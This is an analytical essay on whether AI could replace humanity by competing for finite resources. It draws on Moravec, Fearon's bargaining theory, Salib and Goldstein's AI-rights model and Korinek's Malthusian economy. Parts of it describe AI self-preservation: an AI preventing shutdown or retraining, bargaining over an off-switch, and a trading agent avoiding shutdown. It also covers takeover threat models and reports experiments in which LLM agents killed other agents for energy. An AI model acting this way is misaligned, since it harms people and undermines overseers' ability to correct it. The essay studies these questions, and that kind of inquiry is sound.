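# Whether AI could replace humanity only by competing with it for finite resources

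## The argument and its premises

Researchers and economists have argued for decades about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could replace humanity. Many of them think the answer depends on resources. Machines and people both use land, energy and materials, and on this view machines could push people out only if there were not enough for both. Optimists reply that economies keep producing more of what they use, while pessimists reply that the world is finite. Both sides assume that machines could replace people only by competing with them for resources.

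In *Robot* (1999), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec described how robots might push humans out, in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec compared the process to the way placental mammals from North America wiped out most of South America's marsupials once a land bridge joined the continents. "Robotic industries would compete vigorously among themselves for matter, energy, and space," he wrote, and their bidding would raise prices until people could no longer afford to live. Humans would starve as a side effect of robot firms trying to outbid each other, without any robot attacking them.

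Moravec limited the forecast to a completely free market, and he did not think we live in one. Governments collect taxes, which they could use to keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His earlier essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had already proposed that the state tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, so humans would keep writing the tax laws. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

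Joy kept the qualification in his quotation, but he called the passage a "textbook dystopia" and took Moravec's considered view to be that robots will eventually succeed us. He also set Moravec's passage beside one by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had described several ways humans could be displaced, none of which depended on prices. Joy himself had a different worry, that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines can copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or malicious act could multiply.

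Moravec's robots can do every job that people do. Most writers would now call such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions of the term differ. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* uses "generally intelligent" for systems that match or surpass human intelligence. The IC² Institute at the University of Texas requires superhuman ability in all domains, which others would call superintelligence. The useful distinction for an argument about resources is between AGI, which can do every physical or mental task a human worker can, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in every domain that matters.

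An AI's ability to do physical work matters to this argument. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Such a system could outthink everyone and still need human miners and electricians. AGI in the full sense could do that physical work itself. Superintelligence also raises the possibility of an AI powerful enough to take what people refuse to sell.

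### The optimistic argument

Written out in steps, the optimists' case runs as follows.

1. If AI takes nothing that humans need, humans can carry on as they do now.
2. So AI replaces humans only by taking what they need.
3. AI must take what humans need only if the total is fixed.
4. The total is not fixed, because production enlarges it.

Therefore AI will not replace humanity.

This is a reconstruction. Optimists in print tend to assert one or two of the steps and leave the others tacit.

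The most forceful defence of the claim that production enlarges the total is *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from a16z, a venture capital firm with an obvious interest in AI. The firm accuses pessimists of assuming a "zero-sum competition" in which workers lose whatever machines gain. Its main example is farming. Roughly a third of employed Americans worked on farms early in the twentieth century, but about 2 percent did by 2017. Farm output almost tripled over that period, and the displaced workers found jobs in factories, offices and hospitals. In Project Syndicate's *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off*, the economist Michael Strain also attributed the fear of mass unemployment to a "zero-sum mentality".

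Both essays are about jobs, and neither addresses Moravec's worry that machines might outbid people for food and land. The farm example is also a limited guide to AGI. Former farmhands could move into office work because tractors could not do it, whereas AGI could. People might still find paid work alongside AGI, but the farm example does not show whether they would.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, comes closer to applying the argument to survival. It considers an AGI that wants more energy and whose goals differ from those of its makers. The AGI might seize the power grid. It might also invent a better way of collecting energy, or share the existing supply, because fighting people who resist takes a lot of resources. The essay concludes that catastrophe is unlikely, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion of the numbered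 argument. It also concedes that an AGI could ruin us without meaning to, much as humans have ruined rainforest species they never thought about.

Other optimists deny that there is any contest, for reasons unrelated to production. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, argued that nobody is designing AI to fight humans for the same resources, and that humans will keep setting its goals. If he is right, AI would not take resources from humans even if the supply were fixed, because it would not be pursuing them for itself.

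Richards and colleagues write that "AI is not competing for resources with human beings." AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and cables, they argue, so a clever AI would have reason to keep humans around. However, they do not accept step 2. They list three ways in which one species drives another extinct: competition for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changes to the climate or the habitat. They also allow that a superintelligence with a fully automated supply chain might "perhaps" decide that humans were a drain on resources. That is a large concession, because AGI would make full automation possible.

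Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, says in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that he is not worried, because most resources are in space and AIs will go there. He is cheerful about the future but does not expect humans to keep their position in it, and he says in the same answer that he has been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him.

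### What "replace" can mean

Schmidhuber's answer makes sense once we distinguish the meanings of "replace". The starkest is extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, used this sense when he imagined that AIs "take over, they kill us all" and asked whether it would be so bad. If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* reproduces his remark.

Human numbers could also shrink over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, as AI systems multiply, each one gets less of the human effort that keeps it aligned with human interests, until alignment disappears. If AI can also outgrow humanity without human help, the human population declines towards zero.

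People might instead all survive but lose their economic role. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes one way this could happen. If millions of AGI workers join the labour force while the stock of factories and roads grows more slowly, each extra worker adds less to output and wages crash, even though total output can keep rising.

People might also lose control. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, outlines the standard case for AI risk, in which superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future by gathering power and resources. In Kaczynski's version, as Joy quotes it, machines gain control without seizing power. People hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

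The optimistic argument can succeed for one of these meanings and fail for another, as in Moravec's retirement plan. Suppose robots do all the work, output is enormous, and taxes give everyone a good living. The robots have taken nothing that people need to live, so humanity survives, as the optimist promised. But people no longer have any part in production, because the robots do the jobs more cheaply. Step 2 is therefore false if "replace" means taking over humanity's economic role.

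An optimist could repair the argument by counting a job among the things humans need. Step 4 would then have to say that production enlarges the supply of jobs for people, which, once AGI exists, is much harder to show than that it enlarges the supply of goods. Control is a less clear case. Moravec's pensioners keep the vote and formally rule, but he also expected the superintelligent companies to steer their customers "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers".

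### From "need not take" to "will not take"

Even if the argument is only about survival, it is missing a premise. Steps 3 and 4 establish that AI does not *have* to take what humans need, but the conclusion requires that it *won't*. The optimist has to add that AI takes from people only when it has no other way of getting what it wants. This premise is nearly always unstated, and it is far from obvious, since people commit burglary in growing economies too.

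*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a model in which the added premise fails. In each period, a superintelligence can trade with humans, steal from them or skim off part of what they have. Humans can then do nothing, impose a sanction or flee. The AI never trades, because stealing or skimming always gains it more. This result assumes that sanctions gain the humans nothing. The Effective Altruism Forum essay's point about the losses from fighting would be stronger for a weaker AI that people could hurt. So the optimist needs to compare what an AI would expend on taking resources with what it would expend on making more, and economic growth alone does not settle that comparison.

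A related problem is who gets the extra output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures human wellbeing as $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $x$ is the share of all resources in human hands and $s$ is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans hold all resources and productivity is 1, so wellbeing is $1 - e^{-1}$. To do equally well afterwards, humans need $sx = 1$, or a share of $1/s$. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them.

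This is the most attractive version of the optimists' point about production, but the formula does not ensure that humans receive their tenth. An AI that needs nothing from people, does not care about them and has no reason to fear them loses output with every unit it leaves them and gets nothing back. Mohseni concludes that people stay as well off as before only if they have leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. He also cites Barnett's contrary argument that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them. Barnett may well be right about harm, but that would not explain why the AI would set aside the tenth.

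### The pessimistic version

Pessimists accept steps 2 and 3 but reject step 4. Michael Cohen, co-author of a 2022 paper on advanced artificial agents, said in an interview that finite resources make competition "unavoidable" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Oh, Not This Again*). *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and survival-driven AI as two species competing for finite resources under "survival of the fittest". It allows that this competition may turn into collaboration, and it treats AI that serves human interests separately.

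Moravec only implies that resources are limited. In the passage from *Robot*, he never calls the stock fixed, but prices can soar as he describes only if supply lags behind what the robots want. Eight years earlier, he had taken the opposing view. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), machines replace humans "in every essential task" and then move production out into the solar system, leaving the Earth as a nature preserve.

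Denying step 4 blocks the optimist's argument but does not show that humanity is in danger. A condition is *necessary* for replacement if replacement cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if replacement always follows from it. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. The optimist claims that a fixed total of resources is necessary for replacement, so there is no danger without one. The pessimist has to show that a fixed total is sufficient, which means showing that it makes AI take what people need and that this loss then wipes them out. Steps 2 and 3 are both "only if" claims, so they establish neither link.

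One clear counterexample is enough to refute either claim. Moravec's taxed robots would count against sufficiency, because matter, energy and space are still limited in that story, yet people live well on their pensions, at least while the taxes last. Another scenario in the Kaczynski passage counts against necessity. A small elite controls the machines, no longer needs anyone's labour, and uses propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out. Humans give the orders, so this is not quite a case of AI replacing people. But the elite could eliminate everyone else because it regarded them as a burden, even if it had plenty of land and energy.

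## How zero-sum differs from finite, scarce and rival

"Finite" describes a resource, whereas "zero-sum" describes how the interests of two parties are related. Pessimists who deny that production enlarges the total often overlook this distinction when they conclude that people and machines must fight over what there is. Cohen, for example, says that finite resources make competition "unavoidable".

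The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, founded the field. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, and constant-sum if they add up to the same number in every outcome. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Adding 50 to both players' payoffs in every outcome would change the total from 0 to 100, but not how either player should play. In a two-player constant-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than any other.

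In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this "pure conflict". He thought it would arise in a war of complete extermination but not in ordinary wars, where both sides want to limit the damage. Most conflicts have what he called mixed motives, because each side wants a larger share but neither wants to wreck what they are sharing. Extermination is one of the things people fear from AI, but an AI that wanted land or energy would still prefer to get it undamaged.

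A resource can be finite, scarce, rival or fixed, and each of these can be true without the others. A resource is finite if it has an upper limit. Free radio stations in a country town are finite because the dial has room for only so many. But listeners may have all the stations they want, one person's listening doesn't interfere with another's, and people can add stations until the dial is full. A resource is scarce if people want more of it than is freely available. Medical discoveries are scarce, even though they have no known limit, research adds to them, and any number of hospitals can use the same one.

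A good is rival if one person's use of it makes it unavailable to others. Customer numbers are rival because two customers cannot have the same one, but a company can issue as many as it likes. A fixed factor is an input to production that investment cannot increase over the period in question. For a record company, songs more than a century old are a fixed factor this year. But their number grows every year without limit, there are already more than any choir could sing, and singing one does not use it up.

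People may treat "finite", "scarce", "rival" and "zero-sum" as interchangeable because farmland is more or less all four. Yet two farmers who want the same field do not have wholly opposed interests. If a fight would trample the crop, both would prefer some division of the field to fighting over it.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an AI and a human population both want the same 100 units of energy, and nobody can produce any more. They can agree to give the AI $x$ units and the humans $100 - x$, or they can fight, and the winner takes everything. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning.

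The pessimist's case is strongest when each side values every unit equally and fighting destroys nothing of value. If the AI has probability $p$ of winning all 100 units, a fight gives it $100p$ units on average and gives the humans $100(1-p)$. These add up to 100, as does every peaceful division, so the game is constant-sum and no division is better than a fight for both sides. At even odds, for example, each side expects 50 units from a fight and would rather fight than accept 49.

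Now suppose that fighting destroys 20 units. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same proportions to apply the theory of war to AI. The winner gets 80 units, so at even odds a fight is worth only 40 to each side. Both now prefer any division that gives the AI between 40 and 60. For other odds, the condition is

$$80p < x < 20 + 80p.$$

The range is always 20 units wide, because by agreeing the two sides save the 20 units that a fight would destroy. The energy is still finite, scarce, rival and fixed, but the game is no longer constant-sum.

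The sides still disagree about where in the range to settle, and the range depends on each side's chance of winning a fight. If the AI has a 90 percent chance, it will insist on at least 72 units, which leaves the humans between 8 and 28. That may be too little for people to live on, even though both sides do better than they would by fighting.

The range also changes if payoffs stop rising once needs are met. Suppose each side needs 40 units and has no use for more. The winner of a fight takes 80 units but benefits from only 40, so at even odds a fight is worth 20 to each side. Both would rather accept any division that gives the AI between 20 and 80 units than fight, and if it gets between 40 and 60, both have all they need. These ranges would be the same if fighting destroyed nothing, since the winner would have no use for the extra units.

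If only the humans' payoff flattens, peace becomes easier to reach, but the humans' bargaining position weakens. An AI with unbounded aims still insists on at least 40 units, while the humans will now accept anything over 20, so the AI can hold out for almost 80.

### Why parties fight when they could agree

If there is nearly always a deal that is better than fighting, it is puzzling that wars happen. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which much of the later theory of war builds on. He argued that showing that a government expected to gain from a war is not enough to explain the war. One also has to explain why the two sides did not agree beforehand on roughly what the war would decide and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon set aside leaders who are irrational or who leave others to bear those losses, and found three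 explanations that could work for rational states.

One is private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose that in the 100-unit example the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, while the humans put their own at 60 percent. The AI will insist on 64 units and the humans on 48, which makes 112, so no division satisfies both. Fearon stressed that disagreement alone does not explain a war, because rational parties could share what they know. They don't because each would gain by bluffing, so neither can believe the other.

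Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AI. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so put their chance of victory at 100 percent. Proving one's strength can also mean losing some of it. If an AI revealed a secret way into a power grid to show that it was dangerous, people could then close off that access.

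Fearon's second explanation is that the parties cannot commit to a deal. Suppose that the humans and the AI divide 100 units in each of three years. Each side has an even chance of winning a fight in the first year, but from the second year on the AI would win 90 percent of the time. A fight at any point settles the matter for good and leaves the winner with 80 units a year. If the humans fight at once, they can expect half of 240 units, or 120. If they wait, the AI need only offer them what they would expect from fighting later, which is a tenth of 160, or 16 units over the last two years. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would have only 116 in total. So they fight, although an equal split every year would have given each side 150. The AI might sincerely offer that split in the first year, but nothing would make it keep to the offer in the second.

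These numbers depend on a sudden shift in power. If the AI's odds rose to only 60 percent, the humans could expect 64 units from the last two years, and a first-year share of just over 56 would be enough to keep them from fighting. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect sudden shifts, including that AI systems may improve their own designs. He also points out that some deals would themselves shift power. People may want a reliable off-switch, for example, but an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Compromising on a partial off-switch would not solve the problem, because any compromise would also affect who has more power later.

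Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. He found it less convincing than the other two, because states can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots. Survival seems a better example of an indivisible stake than most of his. Suppose that people need 30 units to stay alive and the AI would win a fight 90 percent of the time. The AI expects 72 units from fighting, so it will leave them at most 28. They would die under any division it would accept, so they do better to fight, with a one in ten chance of winning.

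In principle, a lottery would solve this. If the humans had a 90 percent chance of getting 30 units and a 10 percent chance of getting nothing, the AI would expect 73 units, slightly more than the 72 it could expect from a fight, and people would very probably live. But if the humans won the draw, the AI would have only 70 units and could expect more by fighting, so the lottery would work only if the AI kept its promise to accept the result.

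### Rights as a way out of the conflict

The best-known proposal for solving the commitment problem between humans and AI is to give AIs legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing goals of its own has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and a capable system with such goals has good reason to prevent that. The paper counts both as forms of "attack", meaning any attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

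| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever the humans do, and the same reasoning holds for the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

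The payoffs add up to 2,000, 5,000 or 6,000, depending on the outcome, so the game is far from zero-sum, yet it ends in all-out conflict. Showing that humans and AI have a great deal to gain from peace is therefore not enough to show that they will get it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be switched off or deleted would be a fragile remedy, because it mostly transfers value from humans to AIs. In their model, people go on exploiting AIs but treat them better, so the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and the humans get 3,500. The AI has to get more than 1,000 or it will attack, and the humans have to get more than 3,000 or they won't exploit it. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to share. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to share, and no transfer can meet both conditions. An AI would also have reason to doubt the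 promise, because the more generous it is, the more people give up by keeping it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victim could not sue after being destroyed. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking at the start. Peace is then better for both sides, and neither has to trust the other with anything larger than the next trade.

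This calculation does not discount future gains. If each trade is worth 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 300, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just increase the number of trades needed, but here that is true only if the discount is less than 0.06 percent per trade. A discount that small is plausible if humans and AIs make thousands of trades a day, but much less plausible if they make a few large ones each year.

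Trust does not become unnecessary either. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the new game, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. An AI that expects an attack should still attack, since that gets it 1,000 and trading gets it nothing. If trade is worth a total of $V$ to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also trade is greater than

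$$\frac{1000}{V - 4000}.$$

That chance has to be about 99.9 percent at 1,667 trades, 50 percent at 2,000, and about 10 percent at 4,667. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both outcomes are possible, and suggest that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

People could also repeal the rights later. The paper argues that neither side will want to give up a profitable trade, but this holds only while nobody knows when the trade will end. If both sides could foresee the last trade, each would want to attack just before it. Each would expect the other to think the same, so it would want to attack earlier still. Repeating this reasoning would lead each side to want to attack at the very beginning.

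The hardest objection is that AI may keep getting stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that their incentives would not work on an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with it. They also accept that the rights could speed up the arrival of such an AI, because a system that can own property can buy computing power and influence. They suggest pairing the rights with duties, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and with harsh penalties. But those penalties deter an AI only while people are strong enough to impose them.

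In defence of the proposal, they argue that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore the losses from conflict and the benefits of trade. They admit one exception, which requires a much less powerful AI. If a shortage of energy limits an AI's output, and people need that energy to live, the AI may lose more by keeping them alive than it gains from their work.

This exception applies to Moravec's robots. To outbid people for land and energy, they would need the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs. Their model treats humanity as a single player that gains from every trade, so it leaves out trades between AIs that raise the price of food for everyone else. The proposal might well make a war less likely, but it would not protect people from being outbid.

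### Whether greater ability makes power zero-sum

A pessimist might reply that the room for agreement exists only because the parties are not yet good at competing. One mathematical result seems to support this. Stavrianos, working with the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, studied how much power several players can have at once. He defined a player's POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) as the highest payoff the player could expect given what the others are doing, averaged over the goals the player might have.

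His theorem covers constant-sum games. If the payoffs always add up to $c$, then

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i \geq c,$$

and the two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. The proof is short. A player's POWER is at least as large as the payoff it actually expects, and those expected payoffs add up to $c$. The total can exceed $c$ only if somebody is missing an opportunity.

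Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If two beginners both always play rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both learn to choose at random, neither can expect to score above 0, so the total falls to 0. As the players improve, they lose the chance to exploit each other's mistakes. Stavrianos suggests that this is part of a more general pattern, in which agents find power scarcer as they get smarter.

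The theorem assumes that humans and AI are in a zero-sum relationship, so it cannot show that they are. Salib and Goldstein's trading game is not constant-sum. Mutual attack and continued trade are both equilibria in that game, meaning that each player is making the best response to the other. Total POWER is 2,000 under mutual attack and more than 10,000 under trade, and cleverer players would not necessarily end up with the lower total.

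### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have also begun to test how AI systems behave when resources run short. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents run by eight language models into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of creatures foraging on a grid. The agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and they died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it had. The researchers told the agents these rules but gave them no goal.

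In the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more on the grid. This is close to a constant-sum game. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit per step, so the pair have about 40 steps of life between them, however they divide the energy. An attack only transfers some of those steps from one agent to the other.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and those running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 percent of trials. In many trials, the two agents kept looking for food together until both starved. If a zero-sum situation were enough to make AI systems fight, all eight models should have attacked. But each agent could see only a small area around it, so it could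 not know that there was no food to find.

Some agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also killed others in longer runs, where new energy kept appearing, so agents did not attack only when energy had run out.

The results also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 percent to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the model could equally have been writing whatever seemed to fit the story it was given, and different behaviour fits a story about starvation than one about a game.

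The paper also says that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both larger models, never attacked in the two-agent test. The paper does not give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so 83 percent probably means five attacks out of six. All eight models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and none was dealing with a human.

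Limited resources can put an AI in conflict with people even when nobody is competing for those resources. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints*, Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to stop working when their resources run out. They found that the risk of running out can make a rational agent more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for would like. For example, if an owner will shut down a trading program once it loses its $1,000 budget, the program may turn down a good bet to avoid being shut down, even though the owner could easily afford the loss.

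## A model economy in which humans and machines share a fixed input

In the bargaining examples, humans and AI divided a fixed stock of energy. An optimist could object that this leaves out production, which the optimistic argument depends on. The economist Anton Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) presents a model that includes production. Humans and machines both work, both use up part of what they produce, and both depend on something, such as land, that neither can make more of. The source is a set of conference slides that give the main results without proofs, but readers can check the simplest version by hand.

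### Marginal product and the Malthusian economy

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it. If ten people farming a field grow 100 sacks of grain, and an eleventh raises the harvest to 106, the marginal product of labour is 6 sacks, although the average is nearly 10. In a competitive market, wages tend towards the marginal product. A farmer who paid the eleventh worker more than 6 sacks would lose grain by hiring them, and if the farmer offered much less, a neighbour would hire them instead.

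The eleventh worker adds less than the average because the field has not grown. Epoch AI explains this by imagining a copy of the Earth, with the same people, tools and land. The two Earths together would produce twice as much as one. If people and tools doubled but land did not, output would less than double.

In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that a fixed supply of land keeps most people poor. When food is plentiful, the population grows, more people share the same land, and income per head falls until it only just covers what a person needs to live, called the subsistence cost. Economists call an economy that works this way Malthusian. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes that in such an economy "the marginal human was dispensable". Rich countries escaped during the Industrial Revolution, when technology began to improve faster than the population grew,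 and their output has since risen about twentyfold.

Machines could bring back the Malthusian economy even if the human population stopped growing. If a machine can do a person's job, building a million machines leaves less land for each worker, human or machine, just as adding a million human workers would.

### Humans and machines as two populations

Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment that people invest in. In his account, both supply labour, and both use up part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply, which he calls absorption. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." Any machine that needs upkeep absorbs resources, whether or not it is conscious.

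*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek 2019), a later version of the talk, divides American spending on these lines. In 2018, human consumption was 68 percent of gross domestic product and investment, which Korinek counts as machine absorption, was 18 percent. He treats government spending as shared between the two. Korinek thinks the machine figure is far too low, because the accounts treat most machine absorption as a business expense. But a company that builds a data centre expects its shareholders to profit, so the figures don't show that machines already take a fifth of output for themselves.

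The simplest version of the model has one product, which feeds humans and maintains machines. Output is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $T$ is the fixed factor, $L_h$ and $L_m$ are the numbers of humans and machines, and $A_h$ and $A_m$ are how much work each human and each machine does. $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on $T$. The formula adds human and machine work together, which assumes that machines can do anything people can, as AGI could.

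A human has to absorb $s_h$ to survive and replace itself, and a machine has to absorb $s_m$. Either population grows if it gets more than this and shrinks if it gets less. Both are therefore steady when their upkeep uses up the whole of output:

$$s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y.$$

Many combinations of humans and machines meet this condition. Korinek's "Malthusian frontier" consists of the efficient ones, where the economy could support more humans only by supporting fewer machines.

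Korinek's slides work with symbols, but round numbers make the result easier to see. Let $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, and let every human and every machine need 1 unit of output. A human does 1 unit of work and a machine does 4. The steady states are then the solutions of

$$L_h + L_m = \sqrt{L_h + 4L_m}.$$

The table gives four of them. A unit of humans could be a billion people. "Rent" is what the users of $T$ pay for it, which in this example is always half of output.

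| Humans | Machines | Output | Wage for a unit of human labour | Humans' share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | all |
| 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 | all |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 | 5/9 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 | none |

The first machines add output at twice the rate they use it up, and the surplus can support more people. Each further machine adds less, because $T$ is fixed. At 2/3 of a unit of machines, the last one adds exactly what it uses up, and the human population peaks at 4/3. Any machines beyond that use up more than they add, so the economy can support fewer people.

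Up to the peak, the relationship is positive-sum because humans and machines increase together. After the peak, more machines mean fewer humans, but machines increase by more than humans decline. Between the peak and the last row, the number of humans falls by 4/3, to zero, while the number of machines rises by 10/3 and output doubles.

This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument, because production does enlarge the total here, and nobody is left to benefit. The warning also comes late, since human numbers do not fall below their original level until output has tripled. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) had earlier described a similar course of events in words. In their account, machines would at first mostly use things of little interest to people, such as silicon, and humanity would enjoy large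 gains from trade. Later, machines would bid up the prices of land and energy. Some people might never starve but decide that they could not afford enough children to replace themselves.

Machines do not always help at first. Korinek shows that they can raise the number of humans only if

$$(1-\alpha)\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}.$$

In the example, a machine therefore has to do more than 2 units of work. If it does 1.5, the human population is largest with no machines, and every machine displaces some people. If it does exactly 1, the condition for a steady state becomes $L_h + L_m = 1$, so each machine replaces one human, and only at this productivity is the example exactly zero-sum. The pessimist's picture thus fits a machine that is no better than a person, while machines that do more than 2 units allow more people to live than before. Lowering a machine's upkeep has the same effect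 as raising its productivity, since only the ratio of the two matters.

### How ownership decides the outcome

The equations allow every row of the table. Which one the economy ends up in depends on who receives the rent.

At the human peak, machines receive only their marginal product, which just covers their upkeep, and people receive all the rent. Korinek suggests this could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". A person's wage covers only a quarter of what they need to live on, and rent covers the rest. In the next row, machines receive 4/9 of the rent and humans have fallen back to 1. In the last row, machines receive all the rent, and a person who looked for work could earn only an eighth of their subsistence cost.

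$T$ is fixed in every row, including the one with the most people, so a fixed factor is not sufficient for replacement. It is necessary in this market, because if $\alpha$ is zero, $T$ drops out of the formula, a person always produces 1 unit, and people can support themselves no matter how many machines there are. The optimist's third step, that AI must take from humans only if the total is fixed, holds up well in this market as long as AI acquires things by buying them.

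In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) considered how machines might come to control more resources. They might save more patiently than people or earn more because they are more productive. They might also use their superior intelligence to extract wealth, or use force, which an AI could do whether or not any input was in fixed supply.

In the last row, machines buy everything the economy produces, because they need all of it for their own upkeep. Businesses can therefore do without human customers. Some people find comfort in believing otherwise, which Korinek calls a fallacy.

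One weakness of the model is its assumption that people multiply whenever they can afford to. Everyone lives at subsistence in every steady state, so the human peak is the largest possible population of very poor people. Korinek and Stiglitz say that people in rich countries have chosen smaller families and kept much of the gain from higher productivity. If the human population stayed at 1 and owned everything, with $T$ still fixed, it would do best to run 3/4 of a unit of machines, and each person would have 1.25 times subsistence. If each machine did 100 units of work, each person would have about 25 times subsistence, which is close to Moravec's comfortable retirement.

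### Korinek's exceptions

Now suppose that machines go on getting more productive and people do not. Korinek's main proposition, which he states for an economy with many goods, is that the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both tend to zero unless one of the following is true:

- humans stay at their maximum, with no property rights for machines;
- machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make what humans consume;
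- human labour is essential to make something that machines cannot do without.

Korinek discusses the example of horses in his 2019 talk. They worked alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. None of the exceptions applied, because horses owned no land, people had other uses for their pasture, and farms could now manage without them.

Ownership offers people the most protection. If each machine in the example does 100 units of work and humans receive all the rent, the economy can support about 25 times as many people as before, even though they contribute little to production. Their wages cover only a hundredth of what they need, and rent covers the rest.

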